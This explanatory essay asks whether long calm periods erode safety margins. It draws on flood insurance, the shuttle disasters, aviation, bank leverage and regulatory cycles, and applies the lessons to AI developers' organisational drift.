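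The number of people with flood insurance rose by up to 9 percent after a flood, then steadily declined. After nine years, the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. The same rise and fall followed the next flood. In communities that were not flooded but shared a television market with one that was, the number rose by about a third as much.

Most communities had decades of flood records, so one more flood should barely have changed anyone's estimate of the risk. Gallagher simulated owners who updated their beliefs using 50 years of floods and could not reproduce the rise and fall in insurance. A model in which owners give recent floods more weight fits better. Owners might forget older floods, or they might move away and sell to people who count only the floods they have lived through. Insurance fell back faster in places with growing populations, which suggests that newcomers account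 for part of the decline. Staff turnover could have the same effect in an AI company, because the people who remember an incident leave and their replacements have only read about it.

This is some of the best evidence that protection fades as time passes after an incident, the third part of the hypothesis. Gallagher did not choose communities because something went wrong there later, and better knowledge is unlikely to explain the fading, since the risk stayed the same. But the 9 percent rise is modest, and dropping a policy was not always a mistake, because most owners paid 30 to 40 percent more than their expected losses.

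### Rasmussen's model of drift

An organisation need not relax just because its members do. It can write rules, keep records and pay some of its people to worry. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained why such protections tend to weaken anyway:

1. Three boundaries surround the workable ways of doing a job. Beyond the first, the organisation runs out of money. Beyond the second, the workload is more than the staff can bear. Beyond the third, accidents happen.
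2. Managers want lower costs, so they push working practices away from the financial boundary.
3. Staff want manageable work, so they look for easier ways to do it and move away from the workload boundary.
4. Both pressures move practice towards the safety boundary, which nobody can see. People notice a budget overrun or an exhausting week straight away, but a smaller safety margin feels the same as a large one.
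5. People try small variations every day, and keep those that save money or effort without causing trouble.
6. Safety campaigns push the other way, but practice drifts back when they end. An accident finally shows where the boundary was.

Rasmussen thought that layers of protection make the boundary even harder to see, because a lapse in one layer has no visible effect while the others hold. Suppose a company makes 20 dangerous errors a year and has three independent checks, each of which stops 90 percent of the errors that reach it. Three teams run the checks, and each eventually saves time by letting its success rate fall to 50 percent:

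| Checks that have weakened | Expected accidents | Chance of five years without one |
|---|---|---|
| None | One in 50 years | 90% |
| One | One in 10 years | 61% |
| Two | One in 2 years | 8% |
| All three | 2.5 a year | Almost zero |

The first team has made an accident five times as likely, yet it will probably go five years without one and feel vindicated. The third team relaxes no more than the first did, but it has an accident soon afterwards and will likely be blamed.

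In Rasmussen's model, cost and workload pressures push organisations towards the boundary of safe operation whether or not there are incidents. A quiet period removes the warnings that would make people resist those pressures. If the model is right, competition and calm would be complementary explanations for shrinking margins, and a company under little pressure could stay careful through a long calm. The model is hard to test, however, because Rasmussen provided no way to measure how close an organisation is to the boundary or how fast it is approaching. Almost any accident can therefore be made to fit the model afterwards.

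### Challenger and Columbia

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Motherboard's *How Mistakes Were Made* cites a presidential commission's finding that NASA managers knew about problems with the O-rings as early as 1977. Gas eroded a ring on the second shuttle mission, in 1981. In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, engineers found soot from a serious leak. In April 1985, gas burned through one ring and damaged its backup.

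The sociologist Diane Vaughan reconstructed these decisions in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and found a repeated sequence. Engineers saw a sign of danger, officially recorded it as a risk, studied it and concluded that the risk was acceptable. The shuttle then flew and came back, and that flight became part of the evidence at the next review. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which people come to treat a departure from their own standard as normal because it has not yet led to disaster. This can happen without anyone being reckless or breaking a rule. After the April 1985 damage, NASA imposed a formal constraint on launches, which the responsible manager then formally waived for each later flight.

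Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, objected to how NASA had calculated a safety margin. Gas had eroded one ring to a depth of a third of its radius, and tests suggested that a ring would fail only if the erosion went three times as deep, so NASA claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the design called for no erosion at all, so any erosion meant that something was wrong. If a beam cracks a third of the way through in a bridge designed to carry its load without damage, the engineers cannot claim a safety factor of three, because the bridge is behaving in a way they do not understand.

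On the evening before the launch, the forecast for the morning was below freezing. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in temperatures below 53°F. Managers objected that rings had been damaged in warm weather as well as cool, and Thiokol's management withdrew the advice. The discussion had concentrated on flights with damaged rings. The undamaged flights had made people confident, but including them would have revealed the danger. When the commission did so, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above.

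NASA grounded the shuttles for 32 months, redesigned the joint and set up a new safety office. It then flew 87 successful missions. On 1 February 2003, Columbia broke up during re-entry, killing another seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had punctured its wing at launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam had come loose on more than 80 percent of the 79 missions with usable pictures, although the design did not allow for any loss. Managers had come to treat foam loss as a maintenance problem. Two missions earlier, foam had dented part of a booster, and they had decided to keep flying while engineers investigated.

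The board saw similarities to Challenger beyond the foam. Managers were again working to a tight schedule, this time for the International Space Station. Engineers had to show that there was a danger before they could get images of the wing. The shuttle programme funded the safety office that was supposed to check it, and the shuttle budget had lost about 40 percent of its purchasing power in a decade.

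NASA's redesigned joint never caused another disaster, but the agency's wider caution faded, and the people who were supposed to object lost much of their funding and independence. Unlike a physical repair, which stays in place without further effort, vigilance has to be funded every year.

### Learning and forgetting after failures

One agency's history is weak evidence for a general pattern, but researchers have also studied larger samples. Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai (2010) used records going back to the start of the space age to measure how an organisation's earlier successes and failures in launching rockets into orbit affected the chance that its next launch would fail. Organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and what they learned from failures faded more slowly. They also learned more from large failures than from small ones.

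These results fit only part of the hypothesis. They suggest that organisations learn little from a long run of successes, but that lessons from a disaster can last. Rocket engineers have an advantage in retaining those lessons, because a failed launch often leads to a physical change in the rocket, like the shuttle's new joint.

Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler (2015) found less durable learning in the pharmaceutical industry. After a serious error, companies concentrated on safety and improved. They then turned back to other goals, such as developing new drugs, and began to forget what they had learned, which made the next serious error more likely. Haunschild and her colleagues describe this as oscillation, because each serious error is both a result of forgetting and the start of new learning. In this account, companies forget because other goals compete for their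 attention, not just because time passes, so a company that kept paying attention to safety might not forget at all.

### The problem with famous disasters

Researchers chose to study Challenger and Columbia because they ended in disaster, so these cases show how drift can happen but not how often it leads to disaster. Suppose 300 of 1,000 organisations let their standards drift, and three of these have a disaster while none of the others do. Investigators will find drift before every disaster, yet 99 percent of the drifting organisations will never have one. If all 1,000 drifted, investigators would find drift before every disaster even if drift had no effect on the risk.

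Warnings are easier to pick out in hindsight. Once investigators know which part failed, they can search the files for warnings about that part and pass over hundreds of others that came to nothing. In 1985, the O-rings were one of many items on the space shuttle whose failure could destroy it, and managers would never have launched a shuttle if they had grounded the fleet over every anomaly.

The sample also leaves out organisations that went through long quiet periods and stayed careful. In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts of the University of California, Berkeley, went looking for them. They studied US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station, which had far fewer accidents than their dangerous work would suggest. In these "high-reliability organisations", people trained constantly and treated small errors as signs of larger problems.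 In an emergency, authority passed to whoever knew most, regardless of rank. In one well-known story from a carrier, a seaman reported losing a tool on deck, where it could have wrecked a jet engine. The commander sent the aircraft already in the air to bases on land, and the crew searched until they found the tool. The next day, the commander held a ceremony to praise the seaman.

This research has the opposite selection problem, because the Berkeley group chose organisations for their good records, and some good records are partly luck. *The Limits of Safety* (1993), by the political scientist Scott Sagan, describes a long series of near misses with US nuclear weapons, although none had ever detonated by accident. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at a base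 in Wisconsin turned the alarm into an order to launch nuclear-armed interceptors, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. An outsider who knew only that no bomb had gone off would have thought the system far safer than it was.

### How aviation kept its standards

Commercial aviation is stronger evidence that drift is not inevitable, because its record covers millions of flights a year. From February 2009 to January 2025, no major US passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person. Standards did not collapse during those 16 years. After the 2009 crash near Buffalo, Congress required most new airline pilots to have 1,500 hours of flying experience, and it kept the rule in 2024 even though regional airlines had lobbied to loosen it.

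Near-miss reporting helped keep standards up in aviation. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing 92 people, after its crew descended too early. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn other airlines' pilots. In 1976, the US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots and controllers report errors in confidence. NASA runs it so that people do not have to report their errors to the regulator that could punish them. Those who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty.

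Aviation also relies on independent investigation. The NTSB became fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975. It publishes its findings but does not write the safety rules, so it can criticise them without having to criticise its own work. Investigators also try to find causes rather than culprits, which gives people less reason to withhold information. In 1991, a controller in Los Angeles cleared one plane to land on a runway where another was waiting, and 35 people died. Asterisk's *Why You've Never Been in a Plane Crash* recounts that the controller testified openly to investigators, faced no punishment and could have returned to work in the tower.

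These institutions give people a steady supply of bad news during quiet periods, but the news can be hard to interpret. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Airline Close Calls* quotes a New York Times finding that near misses in NASA's database more than doubled in a decade, and that nobody could tell whether flying had become more dangerous or people had reported more. If a regulator treated a rise in reports as a failure, people would have a reason to stop reporting.

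Reports also have to lead to action. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. Dellsperger, in *Near Misses*, presents the collision as the result of ignoring warning signs. The NTSB found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and an airliner near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of them, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The regulator had the data but did not move the helicopter route.

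Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley studied US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they improved after accidents, including other airlines' accidents, and after near misses with obvious danger, but not after near misses in which the danger was less clear. So even the industry with the best reporting system learned mainly from events that frightened people. Madsen told Design World that many safety improvements follow a disaster, and that finding weaknesses before one happens is "the gold standard".

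Independent oversight can erode in aviation too. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boeing employees, acting as representatives of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), did much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX. After decades of mostly successful cooperation with Boeing, the FAA had come to rely on that cooperation instead of independent checks. During development, Boeing gave a piece of flight-control software more authority while letting it rely on a single sensor, and judged each change acceptable. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other, in 2018 and 2019.

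Aviation shows that safety need not decline generally during a long period without serious accidents, though some margins can shrink while the overall record remains excellent. The industry has advantages that AI developers lack. Pilots share the passengers' danger, so they have a strong personal reason to object to unsafe practices. Aircraft designs change slowly, which limits passive erosion and keeps old lessons relevant. Airlines also fly so often that many small faults come to light.

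### Applying the theory to AI developers

Barkett and colleagues argue that the organisations building advanced AI are prone to the same drift. They take four mechanisms from the research on disasters and find signs of each in AI development:

| Mechanism | In earlier disasters | In AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Thiokol's engineers had to prove that Challenger was unsafe | Competition between companies and countries makes a delay for testing costly |
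| False assurance from success | Each shuttle flight that survived made the next approval easier | A model that passes its tests and causes no disaster seems to validate the tests |
| Structural secrecy | At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, staff handled anomalies informally and warnings did not reach those who could act | Safety researchers' concerns may not reach the people who decide on a launch |
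| Weakening independent oversight | Boeing employees did much of the FAA's certification work | Companies define, carry out and enforce their own safety tests |

Structural secrecy can arise without anyone hiding anything, because each group in a large organisation sees only part of the work and reports lose detail as they move up. The accident at Three Mile Island began in 1979 with a valve that stuck open while the control room's instruments gave contradictory readings. Improvised workarounds for minor faults had become normal practice among staff.

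Barkett and colleagues think AI developers may be more vulnerable than NASA or Boeing. Each of their historical cases illustrates one main mechanism, but they see all four operating at once in AI companies. NASA drifted away from a mature standard, and Boeing had five decades of experience with the 737. AI developers have no such standard, so whatever the industry does tends to become the norm. Anomalies are also harder to recognise in AI. An investigator could measure the erosion of an O-ring, but people often don't agree on whether a model's odd response is an anomaly at all.

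Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence proves little. Drift is hard to see before a disaster reveals it, so they offer no "smoking gun". Safety researchers have resigned in public and companies have revised their safety policies, but both are also consistent with organisations learning under difficult conditions. Barkett and colleagues say their historical cases show how the mechanisms work, but not how often they end in failure. They cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance in every industry it examined, from oil and gas to healthcare. This makes the pattern look common, but studies that set out to examine drift cannot show how many organisations avoid it.

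Barkett and colleagues also concede that AI companies are much more aware of the danger than NASA, Boeing or the nuclear regulator were at a similar stage. Several employ large safety teams and publish research on how their own systems could fail. Barkett and colleagues doubt that awareness is enough while the incentives stay the same, but admit that this is easier to assert than to verify. The hurricane and flood experiments provide some evidence for their view, since risk experts relaxed after a near miss much as other people did. The aircraft carriers provide evidence against it, because crews who expected failure, and whose commanders rewarded them for reporting it, seem to have stayed careful for years.

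Barkett and colleagues propose a test that uses the revision histories of companies' safety policies. If companies are learning, their revisions should follow new information about safety and should refine or strengthen their thresholds. If deviance is becoming normal, revisions should follow competitive events, such as a rival's launch, and the language should become more permissive. Researchers could run this test now because many old versions of the policies are public.

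The test would distinguish learning from drift, but it would not show whether quiet periods cause the drift. A company that loosened its rules after each launch by a rival might have done the same in a year full of incidents.

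## How does calm lead banks and investors to take more risk?

To test whether quiet periods cause drift, researchers need many organisations, a long record and a way to measure calm, and banking provides all three. It has had hundreds of crises, central banks keep records of individual loans, and economists can measure calm by volatility, the typical size of price swings.

A bank's safety margin is also easier to calculate than an AI company's. A bank's leverage is its total assets divided by its equity, the capital that absorbs its losses. A bank with $100 billion of assets and $10 billion of equity has a leverage of 10, and a 10 percent fall in the value of its assets would wipe out its equity.

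### Minsky's three kinds of borrower

The American economist Hyman Minsky argued that long periods of prosperity make an economy fragile. Minsky (1992), in *The Financial Instability Hypothesis*, sorts borrowers by how much of their debt they can pay from their income:

- A **hedge** borrower can pay the interest and repay the loan.
- A **speculative** borrower can pay the interest but not repay the loan, and so needs a new loan when the old one falls due.
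- A **Ponzi** borrower cannot even pay the interest, and has to borrow more or sell assets to pay it.

Suppose three landlords each earn $60,000 a year in rent after expenses. They have borrowed different amounts at a variable interest rate, and would need to make the payments below to clear their debts in 20 years:

| Landlord | Debt | Yearly interest at 5% | Yearly interest and repayment at 5% | Yearly interest at 7% |
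|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | $600,000 | $30,000 | $48,000 | $42,000 |
| Speculative | $1 million | $50,000 | $80,000 | $70,000 |
| Ponzi | $1.4 million | $70,000 | $112,000 | $98,000 |

If the interest rate rises from 5 to 7 percent, the first landlord owes about $57,000 a year in interest and repayment and can still pay. The second now owes more interest than the rent brings in, and has become a Ponzi borrower without borrowing more. The third was short by $10,000 a year and is now short by $38,000. The second and third landlords may have to sell their buildings, and if many landlords sell at once, prices collapse.

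Minsky summed up the hypothesis in two theorems, though he did not prove them in the 1992 paper. The first is that an economy's stability depends on how its borrowers finance themselves. An economy with mostly hedge borrowers tends to recover from disturbances, while one with many speculative or Ponzi borrowers tends to amplify them. The second is that prolonged prosperity moves the economy from stable to unstable finance. Bankers profit by finding new ways to lend. While property prices rise, even the third landlord can sell at a profit or borrow against the higher value, so lenders see few losses from loans that would fail in a downturn. Minsky wrote that a Ponzi borrower lowers "the margin of safety" it offers to its lenders.

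### How a constant rule can double a bank's leverage

A bank's leverage can rise in calm times even if nobody there becomes more optimistic or less careful. This differs from the usual reading of Minsky's hypothesis, which emphasizes growing optimism. *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk* (Adrian and Shin, 2014) describes how this happens when banks use a common measure of risk called Value-at-Risk. Value-at-Risk is the loss that a bank has only a small chance, such as 1 percent, of exceeding over a given period.

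If gains and losses follow a normal distribution, the 99 percent Value-at-Risk is about 2.33 times volatility times assets. A bank that wants at most a 1 percent chance of losing all its equity therefore needs

equity = z × volatility × assets, with z = 2.33.

Dividing assets by equity gives the permitted leverage:

leverage = 1/(z × volatility).

For a bank with $10 billion of equity, a fall in volatility from 4 to 2 percent has these effects:

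| Volatility | Permitted leverage | Permitted assets | Fall in assets that wipes out equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 10.7 | $107 billion | 9.3% |
| 2% | 21.5 | $215 billion | 4.7% |

The bank can borrow another $107 billion and buy assets with it. Its managers still accept only a 1 percent chance of ruin, and that is the chance they face if volatility really is 2 percent. If the low reading was luck and true volatility is still 4 percent, the chance of ruin is about 12 percent.

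When volatility returns to 4 percent, the bank must sell half its assets to get back within its limit, even if it has lost nothing. It will probably have lost something, because prices tend to fall when volatility rises. A 2 percent fall in its assets would cost it $4.3 billion and leave $5.7 billion of equity, enough to support only $61 billion of assets. It would have to sell about $149 billion, or 71 percent of what it still held. If it had kept its leverage at 10.7 throughout, the same fall in prices would have forced it to sell only $21 billion, or 20 percent.

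Many banks use similar rules, so they tend to sell at the same time. Their sales push prices down and volatility up, which tightens the limit again. Samiri (2024), of Britain's National Institute of Economic and Social Research, explains that when banks expect more defaults, a Value-at-Risk limit can cut lending by more than their lost equity alone would. Evidence also suggests that leverage affects volatility. Adrian and Shin (2007), in *Liquidity and Leverage*, found that changes in securities dealers' short-term borrowing against collateral helped forecast changes in the VIX, a measure of expected stock-market volatility.

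Actual banks follow the formula only loosely. The 2014 paper used the published Value-at-Risk figures of eight large US banks and securities firms. For the five investment banks among them, the formula predicts that leverage will double when Value-at-Risk per dollar of assets halves, but in the data it rose by only about 30 to 40 percent. The fit was much closer during the financial crisis, when leverage fell by about the same percentage as measured risk rose. Between the second and fourth quarters of 2008, as the financial system came under the greatest stress, the eight firms were withdrawing credit, and their average leverage fell by more than five times its usual variation before the crisis.

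The banks' own measure of risk also lagged behind events, because they calculated it from past data. It peaked in June 2009, while the volatility implied by the prices of options on their shares had peaked in December 2008. A bank using such a measure can therefore keep expanding after danger has returned and keep shrinking after the worst has passed. Using such measures also had official backing. The New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, notes that the big US investment banks came under Value-at-Risk limits in 2004, when they adopted the Basel II capital rules.

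### Low volatility and later banking crises

The Value-at-Risk data cover only a few firms and one major crisis. In *Learning from History*, Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018) looked for the same pattern in 60 countries over as many as 211 years. They calculated each country's stock-market volatility for each year from inflation-adjusted monthly returns. They then estimated its trend using only information available at the time, and measured how far volatility had been above or below that trend over the previous five years. They tested whether these gaps predicted the start of a banking crisis, controlling for national income, inflation, public debt, political institutions and recent crises.

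The level of volatility did not predict crises after accounting for these other factors, but long periods of unusually low volatility did. For each percentage point that volatility was below its trend, the probability of a crisis was 1.01 percentage points higher. This is a large effect given that a typical rich country has had a banking crisis about once every 37 years, or a probability of 2.7 percent a year.

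Averaging volatility over different periods shows how long calm has to last to be dangerous:

| Period over which volatility was low | Increase in the probability of a crisis |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.64 points |
| 2 years | 0.68 points |
| 5 years | 1.01 points |
| 10 years | 0.84 points |

This only partly supports the idea that longer calm causes more loosening, because the effect grows for about five years and then weakens. Danielsson and colleagues suggest that unusually low volatility eventually seems normal and stops encouraging people to take extra risks. They also found that a country was less likely to have a crisis if it had had one in the previous five years, possibly because people were still cautious.

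Shorter records of lending and leverage help explain how calm leads to crises. In 37 countries since the 1960s, each point of unusually low volatility was associated with a 0.73-point rise in credit above its trend. In 31 countries since the 1980s, each point was associated with a 0.63-point rise in financial firms' leverage above its trend. The link with leverage held after the researchers controlled for credit growth, so banks were probably buying riskier assets as well as lending more.

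### Weaker lending standards

National totals can't show whether banks were making worse loans or just more of them. Jiménez and Saurina (2006), in *Credit Cycles, Credit Risk, and Prudential Regulation*, tested this directly in three ways, using the Spanish central bank's records of every bank loan above €6,000.

First, they compared each bank's lending growth with its share of problem loans from 1984 to 2002. Fast growth led to more problem loans about four years later, while unusually slow growth made no difference. Second, they followed more than a million individual business loans. Loans that a bank made while its lending was growing unusually fast were more likely to default three or four years later. Third, they looked at collateral, the property that a lender can seize if a borrower doesn't pay. When the economy grew one percentage point faster, a loan was 3.1 percent less likely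 to have collateral. Banks also dropped collateral more readily in good years than they restored it in bad ones, and for short-term loans they didn't restore it at all.

The direction of these results is clear, but the increase in defaults was small. If a bank's lending grew one standard deviation faster than its average, the chance that a new loan would default three years later rose by 1.9 percent of its usual level. If 40 loans in 1,000 would normally have defaulted, that means less than one extra default. Jiménez and Saurina describe the effect as low. It usually takes more than this for a bank to fail, such as high leverage or many bad loans to one industry.

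Because of the four-year delay, a manager who relaxes standards reports higher profits now, and someone else may be in charge when the loans go bad. Making the same bad loans as other banks can also be safer for a manager's career. Jiménez and Saurina say that shareholders judge a mistake more leniently if the whole industry makes it, and that a manager who loses market share by being careful may be fired.

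Spain's later boom followed a similar course. In *The Real Effects of the Bank Lending Channel* (2019), Jiménez, Mian and colleagues found that from 2001 to 2009, banks with more exposure to property gave existing business customers cheaper and longer loans with less collateral. These banks also lent more to first-time borrowers. This suggests that a rising property market can loosen lending standards, whether or not lenders have forgotten their last losses.

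### How loan officers forget

Both Spanish studies are about booms, and a boom brings competition and rising prices as well as calm. Berger and Udell (2002), in *The Institutional Memory Hypothesis and the Procyclicality of Bank Lending Behavior*, tried to isolate the effect of time since a bank's own last bad experience. They argued that a bank's skill at judging loans declines as its losses recede into the past:

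1. Loan officers who lived through the losses leave or win promotion, and their replacements have never seen a loan portfolio go bad.
2. The officers who stay get out of practice at spotting weak borrowers.
3. The bank's internal reviewers judge loan officers largely by how many of their loans fail. When few loans fail, they have little to go on.
4. Regulators and investors have the same problem when they try to judge the bank's managers.

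Berger and Udell tested whether banks' lending grows faster the longer it has been since their last bust, using about 200,000 yearly observations of US banks from 1980 to 2000. They dated each bank's last bust to the year in the previous ten when its reserves for loan losses were largest relative to its loans. Business lending grew 0.53 percentage points faster for each year since the bust. Five years after a bust, it was therefore growing 2.65 points faster, compared with average growth of 6.5 percent. The effect appeared in banks of every size and in both the 1980s and the 1990s.

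This evidence comes closest to separating the effect of calm from other explanations. Some of the tests compared banks within the same year and found that those whose losses were further in the past expanded faster. A national boom, an election or a new law that affected all banks equally could not explain that difference.

However, banks can lend faster without lending worse. A bank may cut back after heavy losses and then lend more as it recovers, although Berger and Udell allowed for each bank's capital and profits. They had no data on which staff had left or what anyone remembered. If loan officers were mistaking risky borrowers for safe ones, we might also expect banks to charge risky borrowers too little, but across all banks the time since the last bust made almost no difference to interest rates. Only small banks charged noticeably less. The smallest cut their rates by about 0.05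 percentage points for each year since the bust, or 0.25 points after five years, compared with an average premium of 3.89 points over government debt. Managers at larger banks may have raised rates to compensate for lower standards, but the data cannot show whether they did.

### Is calm really to blame?

Low volatility might mean the world is safer. If so, a bank with more leverage may be no more likely to fail than before, and refusing to lend would deprive good businesses of money. But if low volatility reflected only greater safety, crises should not become more common after long periods of it.

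Calm can also be real and still make a crisis more likely. In a model of the economy by Adrian and Boyarchenko, of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, banks that can vary their leverage make consumption grow faster and fluctuate less in normal times, but also cause occasional systemic crises. Tighter limits on their funding make such crises less likely but raise the price of risk. People in such an economy would be wrong to treat the calm as evidence that no crisis was coming.

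Most calm periods do not end in a crisis. Suppose an alarm based on low volatility goes off before 70 percent of crises and in 30 percent of other years, which is roughly the accuracy that Danielsson and colleagues found. If a country has a crisis every 37 years on average, 1,000 years of records pooled from many countries would contain about 27 crises. The alarm would warn of 19 of them and give 292 false warnings, so 94 percent of its warnings would be false. It would still be informative, because the chance of a crisis would be 6 percent after a warning and about 1 percent without one. That difference might justify asking banks to hold more capital, but it would not justify predicting a crash.

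Credit growth is the most plausible rival explanation, because economists already knew that lending booms often precede crises. Danielsson and colleagues compared how well credit growth and low volatility predict crises, using a score that is 50 percent for a coin toss and 100 percent for perfect prediction. Credit growth scored 72 percent in an earlier study by Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor. For the same countries and crises, low volatility scored 80 percent, and the two together scored 85 percent, although the studies used different models. Low volatility seems to contain information that credit growth does not. The two explanations are also partly compatible, since calm may cause crises by encouraging people to borrow. But credit can also boom for other reasons, such as deregulation or low interest rates, and the evidence is observational, so it cannot prove that calm causes crises.

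The pattern also has exceptions. Low volatility did not predict crises between 1800 and 1913, which Danielsson and colleagues think is because few people owned shares and most banks were partnerships. They also found no relationship in 24 rich countries between 1967 and 2006, with either of two lists of crises. The same countries did show the effect over the full two centuries, so the shorter period may have had too few crises to show it.

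### What carries over to AI

The clearest lesson for AI is that limits based on recent losses can allow more risk after a calm period. Suppose an AI company will accept one serious failure a year and estimates that its agents cause one in every 10 million tasks, so it allows 10 million tasks a year. After a quiet year, it lowers the estimate to one in 20 million and doubles the number of tasks. If the quiet year was luck and the true rate is still one in 10 million, the company should now expect two serious failures a year, even though its limit is still one. Google already considers past harm when it judges misuse risk, so a mild version of this is possible today.

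An AI company would also find it hard to reverse the expansion. A bank can sell assets, though perhaps at a poor price. An AI company can shut off a model quickly, but by then hospitals or software firms may have reorganised their work around it, and managers will be reluctant to cut them off just because an estimate has been revised.

Rewards for short-run results also apply to AI companies. An executive who shortens testing gets an earlier launch this quarter, while the harm may appear years later or in a model that a different team released. If every company has shortened its tests, each executive can defend the decision by pointing to the others. As with loan officers, a company cannot easily tell a good monitoring team from a poor one if neither has had a serious failure to catch.

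But AI companies, unlike banks, can't check their risk estimates against market prices. In 2008, option prices showed the danger about six months before the banks' own measure of risk peaked. No comparable market tracks the risk of a serious AI incident, and a developer's share price also reflects expected profits. Without this check, overconfidence could last longer. However, calm is less likely to loosen safety margins automatically in AI than in banking, because AI companies have no daily risk figure that lets them deploy more when it falls. If calm does loosen their margins, it will probably do so through people's judgement, which responds less predictably than a formula.

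AI also has very few cycles to learn from. Danielsson and colleagues had about 3,700 yearly observations in total, but they found no effect of calm when they looked only at 24 countries over 40 years. Advanced AI has a handful of leading developers and only a few years of history, so a similar study of AI companies could easily miss the effect even if it were as strong as in banking.

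## Do regulators relax the rules in good times?

Banks take more risk in calm times, and part of a bank regulator's job is to hold them back. McDonnell (2013), in *Dampening Financial Regulatory Cycles*, argues that rules should tighten in booms, when people borrow too much, and loosen after a crash, when businesses struggle to get loans. He finds that governments tend to do the opposite. If so, the public cannot count on regulation to make up for companies' carelessness.

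### How strong is the pattern?

McDonnell draws on the legal historian Stuart Banner, who studied 300 years of English and American securities law and found that most major new rules came right after crashes. The law professor John Coffee calls the pattern the "regulatory sine curve". Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, describes how it unfolds. A crisis lets reformers pass a law, agencies implement it half-heartedly, enforcement weakens, and legislators eventually cut the law back. Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, traces the cycle back to 1720. Four episodes from his work and McDonnell's show how long rules lasted before they began to loosen:

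| Crisis | Tightening | Start of the easing | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Sea Bubble, 1720 | The Bubble Act, which banned joint-stock companies without official approval (1720) | Repeal in 1825 | 105 |
| Wall Street crash, 1929 | Securities laws, deposit insurance and the Glass-Steagall Act, which separated commercial from investment banking (1933–34) | Early 1970s | About 40 |
| Dot-com crash and accounting scandals, 2000–02 | Sarbanes-Oxley Act (2002) | Lighter audit rules for smaller companies, 2006 | 4 |
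| Global financial crisis, 2008 | Dodd-Frank Act (2010) | JOBS Act, which loosened securities rules, 2012 | 2 |

These episodes don't recur at regular intervals, as a sine curve would. The rules of the 1930s stayed largely intact through decades without a major US banking crisis. If quiet alone eroded rules, they should have weakened much sooner. The easing came after inflation and high interest rates had encouraged new products that competed with bank deposits, and banks wanted looser rules so they could compete. The JOBS Act, by contrast, passed so soon after a crisis that McDonnell calls it a striking counterexample to his own claim.

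The South Sea episode also fits the theory less well than Coffee suggests. Dagher (2018), in *Regulatory Cycles*, explains that Parliament passed the Bubble Act in June 1720, before the crash, because the South Sea Company wanted to stop rivals from attracting its investors. Coffee attributes the act to Parliament's anger about the crash, but the backlash came afterwards, in a century of continued enforcement. The repeal fits the theory better, because Parliament repealed the act in June 1825, during a boom in Latin American bonds and mining shares, when many of its members were directors of the new companies. There was a banking panic by the end of the year.

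Dagher, an economist at the International Monetary Fund, examined ten booms that ended in a crash. They include Britain in 1720 and 1825, the United States in 1929 and 2008, Japan, Sweden and South Korea in the 1990s, and Ireland and Spain in the 2000s. In almost every case, governments loosened rules or supervision during the boom and tightened them after the crash. Sweden fits this pattern least well because, although it lifted long-standing banking rules, its supervision did not weaken, which Dagher attributes to good governance and low corruption.

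Dagher took most of his cases from a list of history's greatest bubbles, so his sample has the same selection problem as studies of Challenger. Hindsight may also have biased the histories he used to judge how strict regulation was.

Crises also don't always lead to tighter rules. McDonnell notes that the Panic of 1893 produced no major national reform in the United States. When regulators do ease the rules, they rarely return them to where they started. US financial rules were much stronger in 2007 than before the 1930s, even after three decades of deregulation. The history supports a moderate version of the hypothesis, in which crises usually bring tightening and some of it fades, but on no fixed schedule.

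### Why rules loosen

Fading public attention does most to explain the timing. In a 1972 essay on environmental policy, the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages:

1. Experts worry about a problem that the public ignores.
2. A dramatic event alarms people, who expect a quick solution.
3. They learn what a solution would cost and who would have to pay.
4. Interest declines.
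5. Another issue takes its place, though the agencies that governments set up at the peak often survive.

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied the "focusing events" that can start such a cycle. These are sudden, rare and harmful events that officials and the public learn about at almost the same time. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989, for example, Congress passed an oil pollution law that had been stuck for years. Birkland found that an event's effect depends on whether an organised group is ready to use it. Seismologists and engineers used earthquakes to press for better preparation, but no comparable group did this with hurricanes.

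Public opinion about banks follows a similar course. Dagher reports that Americans' confidence in banks peaked near the height of both the dot-com and housing booms. Support for financial regulation began to fall soon after 2012, as the economy recovered. He also found that countries tightened their rules more after crises that had cost taxpayers more, so a warning that costs them little may lead to little change in the rules. Coffee adds that rules last longer when the public remembers a villain. Nobody could have campaigned to abolish mutual fund regulation after Bernie Madoff's fraud, but few voters care how large a bank must be before it gets extra supervision.

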